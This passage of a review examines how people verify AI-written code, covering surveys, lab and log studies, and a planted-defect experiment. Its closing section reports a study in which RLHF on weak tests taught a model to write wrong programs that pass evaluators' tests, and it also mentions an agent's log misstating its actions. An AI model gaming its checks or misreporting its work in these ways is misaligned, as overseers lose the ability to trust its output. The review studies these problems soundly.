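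A share of passages can be very different from a share of people. If nine articles each contain one passage about careful testing and a tenth contains five about skipping it, then 36% of the passages (5 of 14) describe skipping, although they all come from one author in ten. The real passages may be less lopsided, but the percentage alone can't show that. Some passages also come from reporters describing what other people do.

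How Fawzy and colleagues chose their sources matters even more. They defined vibe coding as relying on minimal review, looked for signs such as little or no testing, and excluded accounts of experienced developers who applied critical oversight and didn't skip quality assurance. Huang and colleagues' nine careful reviewers would probably not have qualified. Given these criteria, it may be surprising that people checked by hand in as many as 29% of passages.

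The two papers define checking differently, which adds to the apparent conflict. Fawzy and colleagues' "skipped QA" category includes people who ran the code and did nothing else to verify it. O'Brien and colleagues counted running the code as a way of evaluating it, and found it was the most common one. A researcher who wrote "it ran without errors" would therefore count as having checked the code in O'Brien and colleagues' paper but not in Fawzy and colleagues'.

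The two findings are consistent once the samples and definitions are clear. Experienced developers mostly read every change when they work on familiar code with researchers watching, while articles about coding without review often describe people who don't check. The same developer could do both in one week. One of Huang and colleagues' own survey respondents thought that a prototype of about 2,000 lines "can even be vibe coded efficiently".

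Readers who see these figures cited elsewhere may not learn any of this. *The Kitchen Loop* (Roy, 2026), a paper about software that AI agents develop largely on their own, cites the 69% as a share of professional developers and the 36% as a share of practitioners. It also credits Huang and colleagues with finding that 75% of developers read every line of AI-generated code, but Huang and colleagues were citing *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025).

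### The missing question about inputs

*A Large-Scale Survey on the Usability of AI Programming Assistants* (Liang, Yang and Myers, 2023) collected responses from 410 developers, about 4% of those invited. It ran in January 2023, when programmers mostly used AI tools to complete code as they typed. Among people who used the tools at least monthly, 36% said that having the tool find edge cases was an important reason for using it, compared with 86% for autocompletion. The 36% figure doesn't show whether these developers tested edge cases in the code the tool wrote.

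A respondent to Huang and colleagues said something similar about writing prompts: "I make sure to cover every single edge case I can think of." Naming edge cases in the prompt may well produce better code, but someone still has to check whether the code handles them.

None of O'Brien and colleagues' twelve strategies covers edge cases. One account they quote mentions testing for edge cases along with some easy calculations, but it appears as an example of checking mathematics by hand. Other accounts may have mentioned edge cases too, but outsiders can't count them because the consent terms forbid sharing the responses.

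A survey could show more accurately what reviewers check by asking which inputs they tried on their last task and how they knew what the correct output was. The answers would still depend on memory, but researchers could easily tell "I ran it on my own data and it looked fine" from "I gave it an empty file, which should have produced a warning".

Becker and colleagues found that people can be far off about their own recent work. They had 16 experienced open-source developers complete 246 tasks and decided at random whether each task allowed AI tools. Afterwards the developers estimated that the tools had cut their completion time by 20%, when the tools had actually increased it by 19%. The tools were from early 2025, so the slowdown itself may be out of date, but the developers still got the direction of the effect wrong. People may be better at remembering which inputs they tried than at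 estimating time saved.

People may overstate or understate how much they check. O'Brien and colleagues expect some respondents to exaggerate their diligence because it makes them look good, and others to forget to mention a routine check or not think it worth typing. The true figures may therefore not be lower than the reported ones.

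## What reviewers are seen to do in work sessions and review records

Surveys depend on what people remember, so some researchers instead watch reviewers at work or read the logs and comments they leave behind. Researchers planted no defects in the studies below, though in two of them they chose which of an AI tool's own mistakes people would see. The studies show fairly well how people check, but much less well which inputs they try. This is because researchers mostly counted actions such as running the code, and a run with an order of 80 pounds counts the same as one with an order of 50.

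### Studies from before 2025

*GridBook*, an early case, describes a tool that lets people type an analysis request into a spreadsheet cell in ordinary language. Two lab studies with 20 data analysts compared it with ordinary spreadsheets and with computational notebooks, which mix code and results on one page. The analysts worked faster with GridBook than with notebooks. Sarkar, Gordon and colleagues (2022), in *What is it like to program with artificial intelligence?*, describe GridBook users "eyeballing" the results to check that they were plausible. Because glancing at an answer is quicker than testing it, the speed comparison doesn't show how well the analysts checked.

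Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, recorded checking in much more detail. They asked 28 people, mostly students, to check and repair Java code from GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that writes code inside a programmer's editor. Participants had 20 minutes for each of three programs: a path-finding puzzle, a calculator and a system for managing a zoo. The team wrote prompts that would lead Copilot to make twelve representative mistakes. They tracked participants' eye movements and logged what they did in the editor.

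The researchers told half the participants that Copilot had written the code and told the other half nothing about where it came from. The informed group fixed 57.7% of the bugs and the uninformed group 44.6%, a difference of about one and a half bugs per person. Eleven of the 14 people in the uninformed group did not realise that the code came from an AI tool.

This is close to the labelling experiment that would test Spinellis's argument, and the result counts against the version in which people trust code more because an AI tool wrote it. That version predicts that the informed group would fix fewer bugs, but they fixed more and reported putting in more effort. A fuller test would have told the other group that a person had written the code. The groups were also small, and the p-value of 0.042 is only just under the usual threshold. Most participants had never used Copilot, so they may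 have been warier than people who have since had years of mostly correct output.

It is less clear how the informed group did better. They found more mistakes even though they spent 28% less time reading the task description. Tang and colleagues suggest that the group concentrated on the prompts, which appeared as comments in the code. But they also report that the group had a higher ratio of time on code to time on comments, which would mean relatively less attention to the prompts. That difference was not significant at the usual level either.

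Participants ran the code about 7.5 times per task, sometimes after adding lines that printed intermediate values. They used the debugger, a tool for stepping through a program line by line, about 2.4 times. The paper doesn't report which inputs they tried. The recording software saved the code as participants edited it and the program's text output at every run, so someone could probably recover many of the inputs from the original data.

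For the path-finding puzzle, Copilot wrote conditions that returned the sample cases' answers instead of computing them. Rerunning the samples would not reveal this, but trying a new grid could. Several participants found the problem by reading the code, because they couldn't see why the numbers 1, 2 and 3 appeared in it. A count of runs would not include that discovery, and would not distinguish rerunning a sample from trying a new grid.

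### Analysts who began with the explanation

Data analysts have to check that both the data and the code make sense. *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which 22 analysts at a large software company examined analyses by Code Interpreter, an OpenAI tool that writes and runs code to answer questions about a dataset. The researchers chose ten analyses, eight of which were wrong. Each analyst checked between one and four of them, for a total of 52 sessions.

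In 41 of the 52 sessions, the analyst began by checking what the tool had done, usually by reading its explanation or code. Analysts tended to check whether the data made sense later. On 31 occasions, an analyst noticed a possible issue and kept investigating. On 17 of those, they turned to the data or continued examining it, and on the other 14 they went back to the tool's procedure. In 18 sessions, the researchers did not record the analyst noticing any issue. At least five of those 18 sessions involved a wrong analysis, since only 13 of the 52 involved a correct one.

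Reading the tool's explanation first can undermine later checks. One task was to count the items bought in November that customers had returned. This meant counting different products, but the tool counted units. One analyst checked the original data by hand, but used the tool's explanation and code to work out what answer to expect. The tool's answer matched, and the analyst accepted it. The check missed the error because the expected answer came from the work under review, as it does when an AI system writes tests from its own code.

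Another analyst, checking a table of shows by genre and language, said they would feel confident if the percentages for a genre added up to 100, since that would mean every show in it had a language. The table would have passed this check despite being wrong. According to Gu and colleagues, the tool had calculated the percentages within each genre when it should have calculated them within each language.

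Another analyst did better with a request for the five top-rated Nivea products. They noticed that the tool had left out "Nivea Men", which the data listed as a separate brand, and then filtered the original table to look at particular products. This is about as close to a targeted test as the study allowed, because analysts could sort and filter the data but could not send the tool another prompt. The researchers recorded which kinds of material analysts consulted, such as code or tables, but did not count the rows analysts chose to check.

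### Who asks for corner cases

In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance*, Saghi, Huang and Chattopadhyay (2026) watched 20 student programmers solve four problems each, two with access to Copilot's chat and two with no outside help. The researchers were mainly interested in creativity, but they also classified how students checked their work with and without the tool.

With Copilot available, 16 students had it write most of the code, and 11 of them then checked by hand whether the code was sound and followed the approach they had in mind. The four who wrote their own code asked Copilot for test cases that would reveal edge cases they had overlooked.

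Earlier research on hypothesis testing suggested that people would test someone else's work more severely than their own. Here, the students who asked for edge cases had written the code themselves, while most of those with AI-written code checked it by reading it. Four people are far too few to overturn the prediction, and students who choose to write their own code may simply be more careful. Some students who delegated the coding to AI also ran tests, including one who said they never trusted the model and tried its code on different examples.

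Students checked their work less often with Copilot than without it, but for longer at a time, although neither difference was statistically significant. One student working without Copilot tested each part of the program on a few examples before starting the next. Students also had significantly fewer "aha" moments while checking with Copilot. When they worked alone, some of these moments came from finding an edge case, and one student recalled suddenly realising that a solution might fail in some situation. When they used Copilot, it sometimes supplied the edge case for them.

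Copilot improved the results. Raters judged the approach fully correct in 32 of the 40 assisted solutions and 18 of the 40 unassisted ones. But 35 of the assisted solutions ran without errors, so at least three of those had flawed logic. Copilot was using GPT-4.1, a model well behind today's best, so current tools would probably make fewer mistakes. The researchers' action codes don't distinguish runs by input, so they can't show whether Copilot changed how often students tried edge cases.

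### Passing tests as proof

Professionals who supervise coding agents have more code to check and often less time per line. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the authors. The developers described their work rather than being observed, so their accounts share some weaknesses with survey answers, but an hour-long interview gives people time to explain why they skip things.

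The developers seldom watched an agent while it worked. They gave it small tasks and reviewed the result afterwards, often taking a shortcut. Many treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. One had the agent run an agreed set of tests and show the results, because the results were easier to review than the code.

Another developer thought that nobody would need to read the code if the tests were good enough, provided that people took full responsibility for the tests and made sure the specification captured exactly what the product manager or designer wanted. Otherwise, a passing test suite may mean as little as it did for the delivery code.

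*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes the same difficulty in a project where agents wrote the software and did much of the reviewing. The tests and reviewing agents could give incomplete or misleading evidence, so the people in charge had to judge what each check had actually examined as well as whether it had passed.

Other developers treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, or skimmed its summary of the changes. One gave the same prompt to two different agents and felt more confident when their outputs agreed, although both could have misread the prompt in the same way.

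Reading every line doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will catch errors. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and recalled, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." In a count of people who read every change, this developer would look as thorough as an expert. But someone new to a language may not know what wrong code looks like in it, so they may be checking little more than whether the code seems plausible.

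How closely developers reviewed code also depended on the task. One approved every line of code for a larger system because colleagues would make decisions that relied on knowing exactly how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes for demonstrations. Developers also found that after asking an agent to fix one problem, they had to review everything again because it might have changed other parts of the code. Finding a defect therefore creates more work than the test that revealed it.

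Dhanorkar and colleagues do not report how many of the 17 relied on passing tests, or which inputs those tests covered.

### Comments on agent instruction files

On the code-sharing site GitHub, programmers propose changes in pull requests, and others can comment before a project accepts the changes. The comments remain long after the review, so researchers can study thousands of them without interrupting the reviewers.

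Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, examined 2,870 pull requests that changed agent instruction files, which are text files such as AGENTS.md that tell coding agents how to work on a project. About a third of the pull requests were openly written with AI involvement. No compiler or ordinary test suite can check whether an instruction is true or necessary, so this is left to reviewers, some of which are AI tools.

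Yang and colleagues sorted the comments into 16 kinds of concern. The table gives seven of them, each as a share of all the relevant comments by that type of reviewer.

| What the comment questions | Human comments | AI comments |
|---|---|---|
| Something the agent needs is missing | 24.6% | 5.4% |
| A stated fact about the project is wrong | 7.8% | 2.5% |
| The rule may not be justified at all | 3.9% | 0.2% |
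| The content is out of date | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| A command, path or link will not work | 5.1% | 8.2% |
| The text conflicts with another rule or source | 4.5% | 11.6% |
| Spelling, formatting or layout | 2.8% | 19.0% |

Missing content was by far the most common human concern. The shares correspond to roughly 660 human comments and 110 AI comments, so the gap isn't just a side effect of AI tools writing so much about formatting. To notice an omission, such as the exception missing from the contract summary, a reviewer has to know what should be there, and people who work on a project often do. One of them asked for a list of the prerequisites for running a test and pointed out where the existing ones were.

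Human and AI reviewers did not always look at the same pull requests, which could explain some of the difference. In 139 pull requests, though, both a human and an AI tool reviewed a change in which AI had written an instruction file. In 109 of them (78%), a human raised a substantive concern that the AI tool had missed. Human review of AI-written files therefore adds something to AI review, but the share of problems it catches is unknown because nobody knows how many both reviewers missed.

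Yang and colleagues also had three AI review tools examine 446 of the pull requests from scratch, with access to the whole project. The tools raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of the concerns that humans had raised. Newer models have since overtaken the ones the tools used, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Reviewers commented substantively on the instruction file in only 792 of the 2,870 pull requests (27.6%). In another 949, they commented only on other parts of the change. Yang and colleagues included only pull requests with at least one comment from someone other than the author, so the share for all changes to such files is probably lower.

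Some of the remaining 72% may still have been checked. Yang and colleagues counted a comment as substantive only if it raised a concern, so a simple approval would not count even if the reviewer had examined the file closely. About 19% of human comments were bare approvals such as "LGTM" ("looks good to me"). A maintainer might write that after watching an agent follow the new instructions for an hour, or without opening the file.

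The record also doesn't show how reviewers arrived at the concerns they raised. One reviewer corrected a file's description of a command, explaining that the command also ran a full build of the website. The reviewer might have run the command or remembered what it did. Yang and colleagues coded what reviewers wrote, so their data can't show which commands or inputs anyone tried.

### Session logs scored for verification

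*Principal Trait Analysis* (Ikram, McNichols and colleagues, 2026) uses conversation logs from 2,774 sessions in which professional developers worked with coding agents on real software. A language model rated each session from 1 to 5 on a set of behaviours. One was "verification gatekeeping", which meant the developer insisted on tests, acceptance criteria or manual checks before letting the work proceed.

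Sessions with more gatekeeping tended to succeed very slightly more often. Each developer's average success alone explained 6.3% of the variation in outcomes, and adding ten behaviours, including gatekeeping, raised that to about 7.7%. Even this small association may not be an effect of checking, because developers who check more carefully may also choose easier tasks or describe them better.

Developers who reported failures with concrete evidence, such as error logs, steps to reproduce the problem or inputs that failed, had less successful sessions. This is probably because people report failures when a session is already going badly, so the result is not strong evidence against testing. Among the behaviours linked to outcomes, this is the only one whose definition mentions failing inputs. Because the definition also includes screenshots and other evidence, the score can't distinguish a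 developer who tried an edge case from one who pasted an error message.

The ratings are rough. Two people rated ten sessions from a separate set of student conversations, and the model's scores exactly matched one person's 26% of the time and the other's 33% of the time. The two people agreed exactly on 43% of their ratings. Nobody made the same comparison for the professional developers' sessions.

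Session logs also miss tests that people run elsewhere. Suppose a developer asks an agent for the delivery code, opens the shop's website in a browser and tries an order of exactly 50 pounds. If the site charges for delivery, the developer will probably tell the agent, and the test will appear in the log. If delivery is free, as it should be, they may move on to the next request. The log then contains the edge cases that failed but few of those that passed, so it understates how often people try them.

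Chat logs don't record silent reading. Tang and colleagues' eye tracker could, but it needed a laboratory and recalibration before each task.

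## An experiment with defects that pass the supplied checks

Researchers who watch ordinary work rarely know which mistakes were there to find, so Dissanayake and colleagues planted mistakes. They also logged the inputs people used to test the program, so they could tell whether a check could expose a planted mistake.

### Six short programs

The 36 participants were aged 19 to 35 and knew at least basic Python. Each of them had a coding agent write six short functions for handling gym records such as class times, refunds and waiting lists. They had a brief with the requirements and an example, an editor, a panel for running the code on their own inputs, and a supplied set of checks that each function had to pass before they could hand it in. The introductory instructions warned them that passing these checks showed only that the basics worked, and that the code could still break a requirement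 or fail on an edge case.

The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks, had a silent defect in two, and failed the supplied checks in the other two, where a comment pointed out the problem. Participants did one task of each kind, saw how their three solutions had turned out, and then did another of each kind in the same order. One participant left no record of working on their last silent-defect task, so 71 attempts at silent-defect tasks remain.

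### A refund treated as a cancellation

The billing task shows what it took to catch a silent defect. The function had to work out each member's total by adding approved charges, subtracting refunds and leaving out cancelled charges. The agent's code left out the refunds as well. With some made-up amounts, three possible tests come out like this:

| Charges entered | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
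|---|---|---|
| £30 approved | £30 | £30 |
| £30 approved, £20 cancelled | £30 | £30 |
| £30 approved, £30 refunded | £0 | **£30** |

The second test checks a real requirement and would catch a program that bills people for cancelled bookings, but this program handles cancellations correctly, so the test finds no defect. Only the third test exposes the defect, and the reviewer still has to notice that a member who received a full refund should not owe £30, then correct the code and test it again.

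### Where the checking stopped

Dissanayake and colleagues traced every silent-defect task through these steps. Participants did some checking beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 tasks. In 40 they examined a risk specific to the task, in 35 they produced revealing evidence, and in 30 they recognised the defect. They ended up with working code in 28. Sorted by how each task ended, the figures are:

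| How the task ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Made only generic checks | 23 |
| Examined a real risk, but not the one that had gone wrong | 5 |
| Produced revealing evidence without recognising the defect | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed it after a task-specific check | 26 |
| Fixed it some other way | 2 |

The paper is inconsistent about the last two tasks. According to its text, participants resolved both by inspecting and editing the code, but according to a figure caption, a generic check led to the fix in one of them. Generic checks therefore led to at most one fix.

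In more than half of the 43 failures, participants made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example. When they examined a specific risk, they exposed the defect in 35 of 40 tasks. Requiring everyone to test specific risks might not work as well, because the participants who thought of doing so may have understood the task better to begin with. Classifying checks as generic or specific also took some judgement. One researcher classified all the participants' messages and test code, and a second, who independently classified about a quarter of them, agreed 75% of the time.

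Participants did extra checking in 65 of the 71 tasks (92%), which contradicts the idea that people don't check AI-generated code. The results are equally hard to reconcile with the idea that people test edge cases. In 29 tasks, participants didn't examine any particular way the code might fail, even though the instructions had warned that the supplied checks might miss edge cases. If a survey had asked "Did you check the code?", participants could have answered yes for 65 tasks, but in 37 of those the code was still wrong at the end.

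Participants' explanations are consistent with these results. One ran the example tests and the supplied checks, and said that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Another said they "mostly copied the instructions and asked it to handle edge cases", which leaves the agent to decide what the edge cases are. A third noticed that the supplied example didn't include the same word in both capitals and lower case, tested that input, and found that the program failed.

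Overall, participants left faulty code in place in 61% of the silent-defect tasks (43 cases). In four of those cases they knew something was wrong, so the false acceptance rate is closer to 55%. The paper doesn't report how often participants left correct code in place, so it isn't clear whether the people who caught more defects also changed more code that was already correct.

The rate at work will probably differ. The agent was designed to get two thirds of its first attempts wrong, and people may be less alert to defects if they are much rarer in practice. Real changes are also often larger than one function. Participants wore smart glasses that recorded their gaze, which may have made them more diligent than usual. On the other hand, one participant said they put in less effort because the tasks felt low stakes, and an engineer responsible for a billing system has more reason to be careful.

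### Six defects, six catch rates

The overall figure hides large differences between the defects.

| Task | What the faulty code did | An input that reveals it | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes | Merged classes that only touch | One class ends at 10:00, the next starts at 10:00 | 1 of 12 |
| Build class rosters | Listed each member in one class only | A member attends two classes | 3 of 12 |
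| Report machine status | Kept the first reading listed, not the latest | Two readings for one machine, out of order | 4 of 12 |
| Order the waiting list | Kept the first request listed, not the earliest | A member's earlier request appears lower down | 5 of 11 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Went back to treating capitals as different | "HIIT" and "hiit" | 6 of 12 |
| Total the bills | Ignored refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 |

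Most of these rates are rough because each is based on only about 12 attempts. But the gap between the hardest and the easiest is unlikely to be luck, since the 95% confidence interval is about 0% to 38% for the overlapping classes and 43% to 95% for the bills.

Almost everyone missed the defect most like the delivery code. The agent wrote `<=` where the brief needed `<`, and the two give different answers only when one class starts at the moment another ends. Participants didn't rush this task, spending an average of 8.7 minutes on it, compared with 6.1 on the bills. Some may have thought `<=` was right, because a well-known coding-interview version of this exercise merges intervals that touch.

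The result for the class rosters is harder to explain as a neglected edge case, because it is ordinary for a gym member to go to two classes. Only three participants in 12 fixed the code that got this wrong. The brief asked for duplicate check-ins to be removed, so a reviewer may test only someone who scans in twice for the same class. If so, participants again tested the cases the brief made them think of and missed an ordinary input.

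If the experiment had used a different set of six defects, the average could easily have been 20% or 60% instead of 39%. So the experiment is much better evidence of how checks fail than of how often they fail.

### Confidence, time and skill

Participants rated their confidence that the finished code met every requirement. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 when they had resolved the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't, so confidence had hardly any link with being right. O'Brien and colleagues' survey had similarly found no reliable link between confidence and the checks people reported.

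Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was more useful, but mainly for comparing the same person's checking across defects. Sixteen participants resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher (out of 5) on the one they resolved. They gave these ratings afterwards, though, so finding the defect may have made them feel more thorough.

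Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Those who found a defect also had to repair it and test the repair, and the paper doesn't separate that time from the time spent looking. The averages therefore don't show whether slowing down catches mistakes.

Participants who resolved the defect also spent more of the task not typing (62% of the time, compared with 43% for those who didn't resolve it). Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that they were reading or thinking. Some may have been waiting for the agent to make a correction. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish participants who caught a defect from those who missed it.

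Skill in Python helped. Beginners resolved 17% of their silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Beginners weren't correspondingly less confident. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so people who delegated a lot of work to agents had apparently not become better at checking it.

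### After participants saw their results

In the first round participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects (27.8%). They then saw the results for their first three solutions, and in the second round they resolved 18 of 35 (51.4%).

They checked about as often in both rounds, doing some extra checking on 92% of tasks in the first and 91% in the second. The number of tasks with task-specific checks rose from 18 to 22, and the number with revealing evidence rose from 15 to 20, but both increases could be chance. The increase in recognised defects, from 11 to 19, was statistically clear. Part of it seems to have come from reading the evidence better. In the first round, four of the 15 people who produced revealing evidence didn't see what it meant, compared with one of 20 in the second, though these numbers are too small to be strong evidence.

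The results screen may not have caused the improvement. Everyone saw it, so there is no comparison group that practised on three tasks with the same interface but didn't see the results. Participants could also have worked out how the experiment was built. One, who had been sure of all three solutions, said after learning that one had failed, "That made me think there might be a trap in the questions." People looking for a trap may check differently from how they would at work. Showing the results to a random half of the participants would separate the effect of feedback from the effect of practice, but the feedback could still make participants suspect a trap.

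Even with practice, feedback and a reason to be suspicious, participants missed or failed to fix 17 of the 35 defects. Their average confidence on these tasks fell only slightly, from 4.17 to 4.09.

### One correct task in between

Dissanayake and colleagues also tested whether a visible failure would make people check the agent's next piece of work more carefully. Overall it made no difference, as participants caught 38.9% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in their round and 40% of those that came after it.

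The timing seemed to matter more. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects when the defect came in the next task, and 1 of 11 when they did one correct task in between. This would fit the theory that people monitor a system less after it succeeds.

It is also the least certain result in the paper. The 11 tasks came from six people, who may have been weaker reviewers than the rest. The difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty, but they call it suggestive, and the p-value in their main test was 0.046.

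The counts don't quite agree either. Catching 40% of the 35 later defects means catching 14, but the two groups' counts, 12 and 1, add up to 13. If the missing success belongs with the six people, they caught 2 of 11, and the difference between the groups is no longer significant (p is about 0.14 on Fisher's exact test, a standard test for such comparisons). If it belongs with the others, the difference becomes slightly stronger.

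The before-and-after comparison has a different flaw. The conditions came in the same order in both rounds, so someone whose first round ended with a visible failure could begin the second with a silent defect. The analysis counts that defect as coming before the failure, even though the participant had met a failure one task earlier and had just seen their results. Using only the first round would avoid this problem but discard half the data.

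### Other experiments with faulty AI output

A few other recent studies gave people faulty AI output, though none tracked the inputs people tried in this much detail. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) planted mistakes in one-line suggestions shown to 55 Temple University students as they wrote a Java program, without warning the students. A student who needed `count++`, which adds one to a counter, might see `count--`, which subtracts one.

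Students who pressed Tab to accept a larger share of suggestions also accepted a larger share of the planted mistakes (a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would be a perfect match). Some of that is automatic, because anyone who accepts every suggestion also accepts the mistakes. Students who ran their code more often also tended to accept more planted mistakes. Hutchison and colleagues suggest that some students accept suggestions quickly and rely on running the program to find problems. This can be reasonable if the tests are good. Accepting a bad line is also less final than handing in a bad function, and students who accepted more bad lines scored only slightly worse on the finished program.

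*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, with 917 students on an introductory programming course at the University of Auckland. When the AI model wrote working code, the teaching platform usually swapped it for a version with one small bug. Students were better at fixing these bugs on their next attempt than at fixing failures that came from their own prompts. But the platform only used bugs that failed its tests, and it showed students which test had failed. The experiment therefore measures how well people repair code they know is broken.

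When their own prompt had caused a failure, students in that study often rewrote it, and their changes included adding edge cases. By then they already knew from a failed test that something was missing. In Dissanayake and colleagues' silent-defect tasks, by contrast, participants had to think of the missing case while every supplied check was passing.

*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) asked marketing and sales professionals who couldn't program to find mistakes in an AI's analyses of marketing data. They could not verify the analyses reliably, even with plain-language explanations of the code and repeated warnings that the AI often made mistakes.

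Mistakes that nobody planted can be just as hard to notice. In the first study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), twelve employees of a large technology company supervised an agent that used websites on their behalf. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another, a participant ordering food read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the basket and believed it, but the basket on the website held two. Looking at the basket would have been an easy and reliable check, but the log looked like a record of what had happened.

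### What checking costs the reviewer

Better checks might also be more tiring. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this with 60 people, according to CHI 2026 map's review of their paper, *When Help Hurts*. Participants did three Python tasks. The researchers compared working without AI to three ways of using the same model: suggestions in the editor, a chat window and more structured prompting. With AI, people finished faster, got more right and reported a lower workload.

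Stress and fatigue nevertheless rose from task to task, partly because of what Fan and colleagues call verification load. They calculated it from signs such as failed runs, the time before the code first compiled, how much code people rewrote, pauses and switches. These signs are indirect, so someone who was stuck would also score high, and the index doesn't record whether anybody tried an input that would expose a defect.

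*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI assistance increased workload when the task was to understand code, regardless of the code's size or the reader's experience. The paper attributes this to readers having to compare the AI's account with their own, in addition to understanding the code. Fan and colleagues' participants instead wrote a new program. The AI can take over more of the work in that task, which may be why the two studies' workload results differ.

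Fan and colleagues count pauses towards the load in their index, and in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants who resolved silent defects spent more of their time not typing. If people in both studies were using that time to work out whether the code was right, the checks that catch silent defects may be among the more tiring ones. Reviewers could then be least likely to make them near the end of a long day.

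## How many tests evaluators write, and what happens when a model is trained to pass them

Few researchers report how many tests a reviewer writes before judging a program. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) counted them for *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a study of what happens when a model learns to satisfy the people who check its work. In a pilot study, the evaluators they hired often relied on simple tests of their own, writing an average of 2.4 per program, and avoided complex inputs such as large numbers or long text.

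The programs were answers to puzzles from APPS, a collection with an average of 34 tests per puzzle. The people who wrote those tests had no time limit, and they wrote about 14 times as many as the evaluators did.

The number of tests is a weaker guide to edge-case testing than it might seem. Wen and colleagues describe the tests as simple but don't report how many used boundary values. A simple test can still cover an edge case, since inputs like an empty list or the number zero are edge cases for many programs.

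People write more tests when writing tests is their only task. In *How Students Use Generative AI for Software Testing* (2025), students with AI help wrote about 12 each, and developers in an earlier study wrote about 9. *Unit Testing Past vs. Present* (2025) reports an average of 27.1 tests per person in an hour without AI help, and 59.3 with it. But 27.1 tests an hour is only about 4.5 in ten minutes, the time evaluators had for each program in Wen and colleagues' main experiment. They also had to read an unfamiliar puzzle and someone else's code in that time. If the pilot had a similar limit, its low test count may be due as much to lack of time as to the evaluators' habits.

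### Rewarding a model for passing two easy tests

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a model's outputs and usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the original model over many rounds so that its outputs get higher predicted ratings.

Wen and colleagues had too few ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they based the reward on the pilot instead. A program received a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest APPS tests for its puzzle, and 0 otherwise. A test counted as simple if many of the model's early attempts passed it, so the reward depended on the tests least likely to expose a wrong program.

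The model was a small version of DeepSeek-Coder that had first learned to imitate example solutions. Today's models write far better code, so the experiment is more useful as evidence about the human evaluators than about current models.

Ten computer science or electronic engineering students, all experienced in Python, judged programs that the model had written before and after the reward training. They didn't know which programs were which. Wen and colleagues had started with 20 people and dropped those who cheated or were very careless in a practice round. The evaluators had ten minutes per program and could write and run any tests. The interface blocked copying, so they couldn't easily paste the code into ChatGPT.

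Evaluators also earned $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence, $1 for a wrong verdict given with full confidence, and $2 for answering "unsure". A random guess given with full confidence would earn $5 on average, so evaluators had a financial incentive to sound certain even when they weren't. Wen and colleagues warn against reading the confidence ratings as real probabilities.

After the reward training, the share of programs that evaluators approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, but the share of correct programs barely rose. The false acceptance rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Wen and colleagues calculated this rate only on puzzles that the model got wrong both before and after training, and they counted "unsure" as not accepting. The share of all verdicts that were wrong rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

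Reduced effort doesn't explain the change. Evaluators spent an average of 558 seconds on programs written after the training and 540 on those written before it, and they wrote slightly more tests, with more variety, for the later programs. Both averages are close to the 600-second limit, so evaluators had little time left to do more. Nine of the ten made more mistakes on the later programs, but the statistical evidence is weak because the group was so small, and the p-value of 0.049 is only just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

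Wen and colleagues also trained a version of the model that was rewarded only for passing every APPS test. It wrote more correct programs, and the false acceptance rate rose much less. This suggests that the weak reward, rather than reward training in general, made wrong programs harder to catch.

### Wrong programs that passed every human test

Before the reward training, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. It was reasonable to write only two or three quick tests, because they caught most mistakes. After the training, some wrong programs passed all three to five tests an evaluator wrote. The model had never seen those tests, but the training had rewarded it for passing similar ones.

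The reward penalised only the mistakes that simple tests catch, so a larger share of the surviving mistakes were silent defects. This can happen without any intention to deceive. The earlier formula for the chance that random tests find a defect no longer applies, because it assumes that the defect is unrelated to the inputs people choose.

The programs also became harder to read. Wrong programs written after the training had fewer helper functions (small named pieces that each do one job) and more tangled branches and loops. In tidier code, evaluators could sometimes spot a missing condition without running the code. When they couldn't follow the logic, they wrote tests, and the programs passed them. On one puzzle, evaluators easily spotted the mistake in a program that passed 58.3% of the APPS tests, but they were misled by a later program that passed only 26.8%.

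Here, untidy code led people to test more, but their tests weren't good enough to make up for what they could no longer learn by reading the code. This complicates the idea that tidy code leads reviewers to settle for ordinary inputs.

### Looking for edge cases in the code

Wen and colleagues observed that evaluators often began by scanning the code for places where an edge case might break it, such as a line that could read past the end of a list. In a puzzle about shuffling cups, the early program changed the item after the one it had just found, which crashes if the item it found is the last in the list. Evaluators noticed this quickly. They therefore considered edge cases at least while reading the code, even if they then tested something else.

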